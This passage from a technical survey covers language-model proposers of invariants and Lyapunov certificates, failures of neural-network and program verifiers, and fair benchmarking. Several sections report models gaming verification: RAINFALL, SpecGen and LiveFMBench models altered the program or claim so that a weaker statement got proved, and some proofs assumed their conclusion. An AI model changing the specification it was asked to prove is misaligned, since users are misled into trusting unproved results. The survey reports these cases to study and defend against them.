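| Alfarano and colleagues' transformer | 141 | 263 | 41 | 59 |

Leaving the coefficients to a solver nearly doubled every score on the generated systems. The full SLyM system solved 326 of the 600 generated systems and 92 of the published ones. SOSTOOLS, the standard sum-of-squares tool, solved 174 generated systems and 68 published ones, but it can only handle polynomial systems. SLyM solved 218 of the 400 generated systems that are polynomial.

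The published systems are the better test, because the generated ones resemble the training data. On them, the untrained model found 31 more solutions when it no longer had to write coefficients, while training and local search added only another 14. Some accepted functions passed only numerical tests, so these totals include solutions that were not proved.

An optimisation solver can also choose the formula's shape, without a language model. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (Mitrai and Tang, 2026) represents a formula as a tree with an operator, variable or constant at each position, and has the solver choose both the shape and the numbers. When the solver finds a tree that fits sampled trajectories, the method checks the formula on the whole domain and continues the search if the check fails. This needs no training, but the number of possible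 trees grows extremely fast with depth, since a tree of depth 3 has up to 15 positions and one of depth 4 has up to 31.

### When a learned proposer is worth its cost

It makes sense to try a small template first. Linear equations, linear ranking functions and low-degree polynomials are quick to search, and for the two linear templates a failed search proves that no certificate of that shape exists, which fifty failed guesses from a language model would not. A model also has little time to save on easy problems, because the older methods are already fast. SOSTOOLS found all its solutions for the generated systems within 3 seconds each, and UAutomizer took only about 6 seconds on average for the 239 easier loops in Pinto and colleagues' tests.

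A learned proposer is more useful when the right shape is unknown and a template large enough to contain it would be too slow to solve. Examples include the invariant a·y = b and Lyapunov functions with logarithms or exponentials. If the conventional verifier runs at the same time, a bad guess wastes only computing power, and a good one can save minutes.

Even then, the model should leave to a solver whatever the solver can calculate exactly. In CLOVER's four-phase loop, for example, a solver given the template y = ax + b for each phase would have corrected GPT-5.1's arithmetic mistakes without querying the model again.

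## How false certificates have been accepted

A checker accepts a certificate for a false claim only when a premise of the soundness theorem fails: the checker contains an error, the proof rule is invalid, or the statement being checked has changed from the original. Even a correct proof can mislead if it describes a program or machine that differs from the real one. Researchers have documented all of these failures, as well as a milder problem where a tool accepts a certificate without fully proving it.

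### Certificates that passed weaker conditions

The invalid barrier rule that accepted B = x³ for an unsafe system was the result of a mistake, but tools also weaken the conditions on purpose so that their solvers can finish. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier tools, which solved 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those passed a recheck against the exact conditions.

Each tool relaxes the conditions in its own way. FOSSIL 2.0 uses dReal with a tolerance of 0.00001, and its published Lyapunov example leaves out a disc of radius 0.01 around the origin. A tool based on reinforcement learning leaves out a ball of radius 0.05. SynNLF looks for sums of squares with an optimiser that rounds its arithmetic.

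| Tool | Systems tried | Accepted by the tool | Passed the exact recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Vertovec and colleagues' linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| reinforcement-learning tool | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The fifth tool accepted nothing. The last two columns add up to 20 and 12 instead of 19 and 11 because two tools solved the same system.

The eight certificates that failed the recheck are unproved, but not necessarily false. For four of them, three from FOSSIL and one from the reinforcement-learning tool, the solver returned *delta-sat*. The other four came from SynNLF and failed a stricter sum-of-squares check. Cao and colleagues count *delta-sat* and indefinite numerical results as inconclusive. Proving a certificate false requires a specific state at which an exact calculation shows that the certificate violates a condition.

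Some of the eight may well be valid. The recheck used the same kinds of solver as the original tools, without Lean. In LLM2Cert's own successful runs, eight obligations came back *delta-sat*, and Lean then proved all eight exactly. One of the benchmark problems shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = −x³ − y², dy/dt = xy − y³.

The original check of this system left out every state within 0.1 of the origin. For V = x² + y², the terms with xy² cancel, leaving dV/dt = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. This short calculation settles the cases that dReal can't decide because of its tolerance.

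Exact conditions can still cover too little ground. Another problem in the collection, which comes from the paper on the first version of FOSSIL, has the equations

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y + 0.1xy² + z, dz/dt = −z − 1.5y,

and a domain in which x, y and z are all at least zero. When z is zero and y is positive, z falls, so the system leaves this domain immediately. The Lyapunov theorem that Cao and colleagues use requires a domain that surrounds the origin, and this one does not. Their list nevertheless keeps the domain and gives local stability as the target.

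A check limited to non-negative states can accept a Lyapunov function for an unstable system. For the simpler system dx/dt = −x² with V = x², dV/dt is −2x³, which is negative for every positive x, so V passes on the domain x ≥ 0. But from any negative starting value, however close to zero, x diverges to minus infinity. The three-variable system above is stable, as its linear approximation shows, but a check limited to non-negative states does not prove it.

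### Rounding errors

General solvers such as dReal struggle with networks as small as 64 neurons, so researchers have built verifiers specifically for neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between these tools. Two of the contest's 25 benchmarks consist of neural certificates. One has safety certificates for nine control tasks, and the other has a Lyapunov function for a small drone.

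Most documented failures of network verifiers concern a different property, *robustness*. A network is robust at an input if no change to that input, up to a given size, alters the class the network assigns. As in a Lyapunov check, the verifier must show that some expression is positive throughout a region.

These proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verified claim false. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory always reaches the correct verdict, and looked for images that passed its robustness check by a very thin margin. They then altered such images, within the permitted change, so that the network put them in a different class when it was run. The outcome depended on which of several implementations of the same layer the machine-learning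 library PyTorch used, because their rounding errors differed.

Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must either model rounding exactly or overestimate it, both in its own calculations and in the network's. Adjusting a tolerance is not enough. They also suggested networks that use whole numbers instead.

A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still overlook the network's. This is the subject of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The standard double-precision format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, and rounding down gives 2⁵³. The order of additions therefore matters:

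(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A verifier that adds in the second order can prove that the result is exactly 1, the correct answer in real arithmetic, even though a network that adds in the first order outputs 0. On parallel hardware, the order may vary from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues built networks that are harmless in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs in a particular hardware or software environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier helps only if the deployed network uses it too, because otherwise the proof is about a different network from the one deployed. A claim about the deployed network has to specify its environment, and Szász and colleagues argue that proving such claims takes much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as an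 alternative.

An attacker designed these networks. For an ordinary network, the differences between environments are usually tiny, so a certificate that meets its conditions by a wide margin will probably remain valid despite them. But a Lyapunov function has no such margin near the equilibrium, where dV/dt approaches zero.

### Errors in the checker's code

Some checkers rely on a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit L on how fast a function can change. Suppose a network's highest score exceeds the second highest by 2, and L for the difference between them is 5. Changing the input by ε reduces the gap by at most 5ε, so the class cannot change if ε is below 0.4. In general, the certifier accepts if the gap is larger than εL. Checkers for neural certificates, such as Badings and colleagues', use the same kind of bound to extend a result from a grid point to the space around it.

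If the computed bound is too small, the checker accepts false claims. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways for this kind of certifier to fail in a program by Klas Leino and colleagues:

- For networks with extremely small weights, rounding made the computed bound zero. Any gap above zero then passes, however large ε is.
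- A coding error also made the bound far too small for some networks.
- A second coding error made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal. The gap is then zero, so the smallest change may alter the class.

To test the first coding error, Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an image classifier without meaningfully changing its true bound. The certifier then reported that the classifier was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, for changes up to size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within this limit that altered the class for 8,682 of the images declared robust, so the certifier's claims about those images were false.

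The program's design was also flawed, because it estimated part of the bound with an iterative approximation, which can give a result smaller than the true value.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny and proved that its code meets a formal definition of robustness. It calculates with exact fractions and uses a slower method that guarantees an upper bound. The slow part runs only once per network, and certifying each output afterwards takes a few subtractions and comparisons. Most of the effort goes into the proof, and they cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Users still have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the definition of robustness. The proof also covers a network that calculates with real numbers, so it does not close the gap that Szász and colleagues found.

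### Counterexamples that nobody finds

People usually discover a false "verified" answer by finding a counterexample, so the error can go unnoticed if the counterexample is hard to find. In the 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proving every claim in one benchmark. No other tool could refute any of them, and the organisers learned only later that the result was unsound.

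In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems with known counterexamples. They chose a point near each of a set of inputs, then trained a network to misclassify that point by a small margin and classify everything else nearby correctly. They discarded every problem in which strong searches found a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly.

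Any verifier that reports "verified" on one of these problems is wrong. Three of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested did so:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, accepted the same ten false claims.
- The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 of 30 false claims about three networks.

The 2024 version of Marabou and another verifier, PyRAT, accepted none, although neither could handle two of Marabou's three problem networks.

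α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they share a software library. One common type of layer averages small patches of an image, and the library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap. In these networks they did, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimiser.

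Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that a result is correct if they share code. Yet VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, relies on comparing tools' answers to detect errors. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers count a "verified" answer as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

In 2025, they had trouble deciding what counts as valid. Some counterexamples violated the claim on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, first requiring a violation on the competition's own machine, and then also accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of one:

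| Tool | Claims proved, by the exact test | Errors, exact test | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |

Unlike the other tools, SobolBox only samples inputs, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound. Errors by the other tools are rare but not negligible. The exact test can miss an error if no tool finds the counterexample, but both error columns also include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample.

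All the additional errors in the last column are "verified" answers that the exact test had accepted. Some of these claims may be true with a margin of less than a millionth, and others may be false on some hardware, but neither test can distinguish between the two cases.

Testing on problems with known answers avoids this dependence on other tools. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks. The organisers plan to consider using such answers in future scoring. General SMT solvers need similar tests, since dozens of soundness bugs have been found in z3.

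### Proofs of a different claim

Even a perfect checker's answer is worthless if the proposer has changed the problem being checked. RAINFALL's language model and SpecGen both made such changes, which researchers caught by comparing the result with the original.

LLM2Cert largely prevents the language model from changing a theorem to make it easier to prove, because it freezes each theorem before the model writes a proof. The software stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text, for both the candidate and the theorem, and rejects a proof if the theorem's hash has changed. The model can declare a theorem false only by giving a counterexample in exact fractions, which the software recalculates.

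A proof can also assume what it should prove. Ma and colleagues check for this with a list of forbidden commands, which may be incomplete. LLM2Cert's axiom audit is a stronger test because Lean can list every axiom that a finished proof depends on, so an unproved assumption shows up however the model phrased it. The audit doesn't cover obligations that SMT solvers settle, since those have no Lean proof.

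Neither a hash nor an axiom audit can detect a theorem that is weaker than the user thinks. LLM2Cert's definition of safety covers a trajectory only while it stays in the chosen domain. Suppose a state moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, starting at (1, 0). The domain contains every state with x ≥ −0.5, and the unsafe set is a small disc around (0, −1). The state leaves the domain after a third of a turn, re-enters it after two thirds, and reaches the unsafe disc shortly before three quarters. The system is safe by this definition because the trajectory left the domain before reaching the disc.

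The definition is fine if the user knows about it. Cao and colleagues also allow a version in which every state outside the domain counts as unsafe. Many of their problems, including the one with the cosine, use the whole space as the domain.

### The wrong model

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range, at position (low + high)/2. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* used a loop invariant to argue that the method is correct. In 2006, Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported that both Bentley's program and his own fail on lists of about a billion entries or more. The sum low + high can exceed the largest 32-bit integer and wrap around to a negative number. The bug had been in Java's library for about nine years.

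The invariant was correct for mathematical integers, so no check that assumed them could have found the bug. The program can be fixed by calculating the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which stays in range. Fixing the proof requires a checker that models the machine's actual arithmetic, which usually makes checking harder. Current systems, such as RAINFALL, do not always model it.

Some mismatch between a physical system and its model is unavoidable, and researchers sometimes add more to help the verifier. In the VNN-COMP drone benchmark, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that imitates them. The verifier then only has to handle ReLUs, but its proof applies to the network rather than to the original equations.

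Such a proof carries over to the original equations only with a bound on the imitation's error. If the state's rate of change differs by at most e between the two systems, and the slope of V is at most L, then dV/dt differs by at most Le. The proof therefore holds for the original equations wherever V falls faster than Le in the imitation. This condition generally fails near the equilibrium, because even a tiny constant error can move the resting point. The drone benchmark excludes this region because it covers only states where V lies between two positive levels.

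### Network verifiers that supply proofs

When a network verifier finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network. A "verified" answer can't be checked this easily unless the verifier also supplies a proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

Their example is a network with two ReLU neurons in a row. The inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs f = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and the second outputs y = max(−2f, 0). The claim is that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. Marabou assumes that it is, and splits the problem according to whether the input of each neuron is positive:

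- If the first neuron is off, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, so the difference is at least 1.
- If the first neuron is on and the second is off, y is 0, which is less than 0.25.
- If both are on, f is at least 1, so −2f is at most −2. But the second neuron is on only if −2f is at least 0.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so the claim is true. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases. At each leaf, the remaining conditions are all linear, so by Farkas' lemma, if they contradict each other, some weighted sum of them is plainly impossible. The proof consists of the tree and a list of weights for each leaf. A simple program can check it by confirming that the splits cover every case and computing the sums.

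Isac and colleagues checked Marabou's proofs about networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Marabou reported 113 claims as verified, and their proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. Because a proof needs all of its leaves, this left 16 of the 113 claims unproved at first. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed each of the 77 leaves in less than 20 seconds. The contradictions were real, and only the weights in Marabou's proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

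Producing proofs lengthened Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off some bound-tightening techniques for which they could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown relative to the full verifier is probably larger. The proof tree can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The method covers ReLUs and other functions made of straight pieces, but not smooth ones such as tanh.

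The trusted base becomes smaller, but it still contains the proof checker, cvc5 for the 77 repaired leaves, and a preprocessing step that Marabou runs before it starts recording the proof. An error in that step could change the problem, leaving a valid proof of the wrong claim. The proof also assumes that the network's calculations are exact, so a deployed network can still violate the proved property because of rounding.

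Philipp's system requires such proofs for a program verifier's SMT queries. VNN-COMP does not yet require a proof for a "verified" answer, although Kaulen and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

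## Measuring proposers fairly

A sound checker can establish that a proposed invariant is correct, but not that it helped. For example, a proposer that always proposes "true" is always correct, but Quokka's target query is then still the original problem. The system would therefore "solve" every problem that the verifier can solve alone.

If a proposer repeats the user's claim as its invariant, the claim is trivial to prove from that invariant. The invariant query, which checks that the claim is in fact an invariant, is then as hard as the original problem. If the verifier proves it anyway, the proposer still gets credit for a correct invariant.

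Scoring can also be too harsh. *INVBENCH* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Quokka paper, criticises Pei and colleagues for comparing a model's answers with Daikon's. If the model writes a > 0 for a whole number a and Daikon reports a ≥ 1, this method marks a correct answer as wrong.

### What the proposer adds

Better measures compare an assisted verifier with a *baseline*, usually the same verifier working alone. Here are invented results for four problems with a time limit of 100 seconds:

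| Problem | Baseline | Assisted run | Faster of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 10 s | 4 s |
| B | 80 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| C | out of time | 50 s | 50 s |
| D | 60 s | out of time | 60 s |

Both runs solve three of the four problems, so the percentage solved is the same. The assisted run solves problem C, which the baseline does not, so its number of *problems solved beyond the baseline* is one. It does not solve problem D, which the baseline does.

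*End-to-end time* includes the wait for the model's answer, which can change a ranking. In tests by Pinto and colleagues on slow loops, GPT-5.2 averaged 155.6 seconds and their fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model averaged 162.1, excluding the models' own time. With that time included, GPT-5.2 averaged 163.4 seconds and the fine-tuned model 162.9. A model call can also take longer than a check. Faria and colleagues, who had models annotate Dafny programs, report that calls to Claude Opus 4.5 to repair failed attempts averaged 15.8 seconds, while the Dafny verifier averaged 9.7 seconds per check.

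*Penalised average time* covers all problems and counts each unsolved one as twice the time limit. In the example it is 86 seconds for the baseline and 70 for the assisted run. An average over solved problems alone would be lower for a tool that failed on the slow ones. In the termination tests by Li and colleagues, who built RAINFALL, UAutomizer averaged 8 seconds on the programs it solved and RAINFALL averaged 57. The limit was 30 minutes, so each failure counted as an hour, and the penalised averages were 760 seconds for UAutomizer and 304 for RAINFALL. UAutomizer's 283 successes contribute only about 6 of its 760 seconds, so with a limit this long, the penalised average depends mostly on the number of failures.

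The *faster of the baseline and the assisted run* is a natural measure for someone who can run both at once. It averages 33.5 seconds in the example. A bad guess cannot raise this figure above the baseline's, but it does not account for the extra processors used.

This measure also counts lucky runs as improvements. Running times vary, so the faster of two identical runs takes less time on average than a single run. If the guess is "true", the assisted run repeats the original problem, so it would finish first about half the time. Requiring a minimum speedup removes most of these accidental successes.

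An average speedup can also depend heavily on a single problem. Invariants from GPT-OSS-120B sped up verification on only one of the 113 problems in the harder half of INVBENCH, making it 29.57 times as fast. The ordinary average speedup over all 113 would be 1.25, but the geometric mean, which a single large value affects less, is 1.03.

### Quokka on 866 programs

For the 2026 version of Quokka, Wei and colleagues tested nine language models on 866 problems from SV-COMP. Each model proposed one invariant per problem, and UAutomizer checked it.

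GPT-5.2 wrote 710 correct invariants, for 82% of the problems. But with a 60-second limit, these invariants let UAutomizer solve only 21 problems that it could not solve alone in that time, and with a 500-second limit, only one. With the fastest of eight candidates, UAutomizer solved 41 extra problems at 30 seconds and three at 500 seconds. The invariants therefore mostly sped up proofs that UAutomizer would have found anyway.

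The choice of problems probably explains part of this drop. Wei and colleagues used problems that UAutomizer can solve within their time budget, because they wanted to measure speedup. Few of these can remain unsolved after 500 seconds, so the suite can hardly show whether a model's invariants help UAutomizer prove more than it can alone. A proposer that always answered "true" would score nearly 100% on it, compared with GPT-5.2's 82%.

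Different prompts for GPT-5.2 show how weakly correctness and usefulness are related:

| Prompt | Correct invariants | Extra problems at 60 s | Extra problems at 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for step-by-step reasoning | 639 | 18 | 2 |
| standard, without examples | 710 | 21 | 1 |
| with four examples | 756 | 20 | 0 |
| with two examples | 764 | 20 | 2 |

The prompt with two examples produced 125 more correct invariants than the one that asked for reasoning, but it led to only two more extra problems being solved at 60 seconds.

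The number of correct invariants also depends on the checker. When Wei and colleagues used ESBMC instead of UAutomizer, only 455 of GPT-5.2's invariants counted as correct, presumably because ESBMC could prove fewer of them. But the number of extra problems solved at 60 seconds rose from 21 to 30, probably because a weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement.

Most of Quokka's failures were timeouts. In a breakdown for GPT-5.2, the verifier refuted 56 invariants. It ran out of time on the proof of the invariant in 230 cases, on the proof of the claim from a correct invariant in 139, and on both proofs in 121. This breakdown seems to use a shorter time limit than the count of 710, since it leaves at most 459 invariants proved.

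Wei and colleagues examined 50 timeouts by hand and found five recurring patterns. In one of them, the model had only restated the claim. For example, in one program y counts the passes and x adds up the values of y, and the claim is that y² − 2x + y = 0. The model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation solved for x. This invariant is correct and even inductive, but proving it is no easier for UAutomizer than proving the claim. In other cases, the model proposed invariants that are easy to prove by hand, such as c = y in the loop with fifth powers, and UAutomizer still ran out of time.

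Even useful invariants may speed up verification only moderately. When Wei and colleagues gave UAutomizer the invariants it had found itself, it verified 100 randomly chosen training programs 1.86 times as fast on average.

### From "no significant advantage" to a speedup

The September 2025 version reached a more sceptical conclusion, that verifiers based on language models did not yet offer a significant advantage over UAutomizer. Its suite, INVBENCH, had 226 problems. UAutomizer could solve half of them within 30 seconds and the other half in 30 to 600 seconds. The best of seven models, OpenAI's o3, sped up verification for 28% of the easier problems and none of the harder ones.

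Wei and colleagues also ran three earlier systems against UAutomizer, both on the suites that those systems' designers had used and on the hard half of INVBENCH. The table shows how many problems each tool solved within three time limits:

| Suite | Tool | 10 s | 100 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv's, 316 problems | LaM4Inv | 144 | 286 | 299 |
| | UAutomizer | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy's, 469 problems | Loopy | 0 | 133 | 403 |
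| | UAutomizer | 372 | 403 | 413 |
| LEMUR's, 47 problems | LEMUR | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| | UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| INVBENCH, hard half, 113 problems | LaM4Inv | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Loopy | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| | LEMUR | 32 | 71 | 73 |
| | UAutomizer | 0 | 73 | 113 |

The totals don't show how well the tools complement each other. LaM4Inv and UAutomizer each solved 299 problems on LaM4Inv's suite, but LaM4Inv solved 13 that UAutomizer could not, so together they solved 312. On Loopy's suite, Loopy solved 403 problems and UAutomizer solved 413, but Loopy's 403 included 40 that UAutomizer could not solve. Someone who already uses UAutomizer would therefore gain more from Loopy than one would expect from its lower total.

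By 2026, the suite had grown to 866 problems, and the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The basic procedure, with its two parallel queries, was the same, but the main comparison in the abstract was now with earlier systems based on language models. Quokka achieved speedups of at least 1.2 on 81 problems, while the best earlier system did so on 39. This doesn't contradict the earlier conclusion, because a system can save time on twice as many problems as its predecessors and still prove little that UAutomizer cannot.

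LaM4Inv shows how much a score can depend on the benchmark suite. Its designers reported solving 309 of their 316 problems (97.8%). But on INVBENCH, it solved none of the hard problems within ten minutes and none of the easy ones within 30 seconds. It also added almost nothing to UAutomizer on the 866 problems of 2026.

Wei and colleagues report that LaM4Inv seems to need programs that someone has preprocessed or annotated by hand. Its documentation does not explain how to do this, and its designers did not reply to a request for help. Some of the failures behind this result may therefore have happened only because the tool could not read the program.

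### Unequal resources

The time limit can decide which tool wins. On the hard half of INVBENCH, LEMUR solved 32 problems and UAutomizer solved none with a limit of 10 seconds. With a limit of 600 seconds, UAutomizer solved 113 and LEMUR solved 73. Wei and colleagues included only problems that UAutomizer had solved in 30 to 600 seconds, which determined both of its scores.

Even this guarantee did not hold on another computer. When Pinto and colleagues tested programs from INVBENCH on their own machine, with 16 GB of memory for the verifier, UAutomizer ran out of time on 20 of their 123 slow loops. They also counted each loop as a separate case, so one difficult program can count several times.

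Comparisons often give one side more computing power. Quokka makes two queries per candidate, so eight candidates need 16 queries at once, while the baseline is a single run of UAutomizer. A fairer test would give the baseline the same number of processors, perhaps to run UAutomizer with several settings alongside other verifiers. That baseline might solve some of the 41 extra problems that Quokka solved with eight candidates at 30 seconds.

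A newer language model can also make a new system look better designed than it is. Li and colleagues avoided this in part by running RAINFALL, Loopy and LIFT with the same DeepSeek model and a limit of six model queries per program. On 170 programs, RAINFALL proved termination for 161 with DeepSeek, at an average cost of 1.5 cents per program, and for 160 with Claude Opus 4.7, at 28.7 cents.

The same model's speed can also differ between studies. GPT-5.2 took about one second per invariant in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it added almost eight seconds to the average time in Pinto and colleagues' study. Different reasoning settings could explain the gap.

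Finally, some comparisons partly measure whether a tool runs properly on someone else's computer. Quokka solved 353 problems that LEMUR did not, but Wei and colleagues found execution errors in LEMUR's logs. Li and colleagues could run FreqTerm, an older termination prover, with only one of the three solvers it supports because the other two had incompatible versions.

### Duplicates, invalid problems and convenient suites

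Li and colleagues removed 93 duplicates from Loopy's termination suite, which left 188 programs. The duplicates differed from other programs in the suite only in their line numbers. A third of the original suite therefore added no new problems, and any tool that solved a duplicated program got credit for every copy. Li and colleagues kept the programs that appear in both of their suites so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, which means the total of 358 still counts some programs twice.

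They also removed a program from the second suite because it does not terminate. No sound tool can prove that it terminates, so leaving it in would lower every sound tool's score and reward an unsound one.

The choice of problems in a suite may also favour one tool. LEMUR's suite contains only problems that UAutomizer cannot solve within 600 seconds, so UAutomizer must score zero. LEMUR solved 19 of the 47 (40%). Wei and colleagues then sampled 50 other problems that UAutomizer had failed to solve, and LEMUR solved 12 (24%). Its advantage on such problems is therefore real, but probably smaller than its own suite suggests. LEMUR's results are also better evidence than Quokka's that language models can extend what UAutomizer can prove, because Quokka's suite largely excludes problems that UAutomizer cannot solve.

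Other suites are too easy to distinguish between good systems. Bharti and colleagues' system solved every Code2Inv problem, taking 14 to 55 seconds per problem, so a better system could only be faster. Programs in the suites of LaM4Inv, LEMUR and Loopy average 22 to 27 lines, while those in the hard half of INVBENCH average 62 lines and often contain several loops, functions, arrays or pointers.

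### Has the model seen the answers?

Most of these programs are public, so a model's training data may include them. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing results on 270 C programs from before 2025 with results on 360 from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP. The models had to add whatever annotations Frama-C needed to prove a given claim, including loop invariants. Reasoning models succeeded on the first attempt for an average of 31% of the older programs, but only 10% of the newer ones.

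Memorisation could explain this drop, but so could difficulty, because the newer programs tend to be longer and have more variables. SV-COMP also reuses problems from earlier years, so a program from the 2025 edition may be much older.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models had changed the program or the claim. Excluding these cases lowered success rates by about 20% on average. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the share of newer programs solved within 32 attempts fell from 23% to 3%.

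In one case, the original claim was that every entry of an array is 0. The model replaced this with the claim that entry i is 1 if i/65,536, rounded down, is above 250, and 0 otherwise. The array has fewer than 100,000 entries, so the quotient is never above 1 and the two claims are equivalent. But the task included proving that no entry is 1, and the change let the verifier skip that proof.

In one of two other checks for memorisation, Faria and colleagues tested GPT-4, whose training data ends before the sources of their programs appeared. In five attempts without error messages, GPT-4 solved 29.1% of the programs and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, solved 36.4%. They interpret this small gap as a sign that contamination is low. With error messages and up to ten attempts, however, the scores were 34.5% and 70.0%. Faria and colleagues attribute this larger gap to GPT-4's difficulty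 in using feedback, but memorisation may also have helped GPT-5.2.

Second, they included ten newly written programs among the 110. After they accounted for program size and the number of annotations, success did not depend significantly on where a program came from. With only ten new programs, though, this test could miss a moderate effect.

Contamination may also affect comparisons between two versions of one system. The simpler version of RAINFALL, in which the model writes only the ranking function, did better than the full system on the first query. Li and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible reason. The full system requires the same functions in an unusual format, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

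### Evidence from people and real code

A tool that does well on a benchmark may not help programmers. Faria and colleagues built their annotation system into a code editor and tested it with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience with Dafny. Each student did three tasks with the tool and three without. They completed 85.7% of the tasks with the tool, in 6.2 minutes on average, and 42.1% without it, in 11.1 minutes. The study measures the benefit to users directly, but it is small, and the tasks were textbook exercises such as sorting an array and testing whether a number is prime.

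There is even less evidence from real software about loop invariants, which appear in few of the tasks that Di, Chen and colleagues took from Rust systems.

### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test of a proposer could work as follows:

1. Choose the problems before running any of the tools. Include some that the baseline solves quickly, some that it solves slowly and some that it cannot solve. Remove duplicates and check that each problem is valid.
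2. Write new programs that no model can have seen, and match them with older ones of similar length and structure. A difference in scores is then more likely to come from memorisation than from difficulty.
3. Include two trivial proposers, one that always answers "true" and one that repeats the claim. A measure on which either does well is not measuring useful guesses.
4. Give every system the same processors, memory and time. Where possible, also give the systems that use a language model the same model, settings and number of queries.
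5. Ask the designers of each competing tool to confirm that it is set up correctly, and report crashes and unreadable programs separately from failed proofs.
6. After each proof, compare the program and the claim with the originals.
7. Start the clock when the system receives the program, and include the time the model takes. Run everything several times, the baseline included, and count a speedup only if it exceeds the normal variation between runs.
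8. At several time limits, publish which problems each system solved, so that others can count those beyond the baseline and those that only the baseline solved. Report the penalised average time, the average for the faster of the two runs, and the cost of the model.
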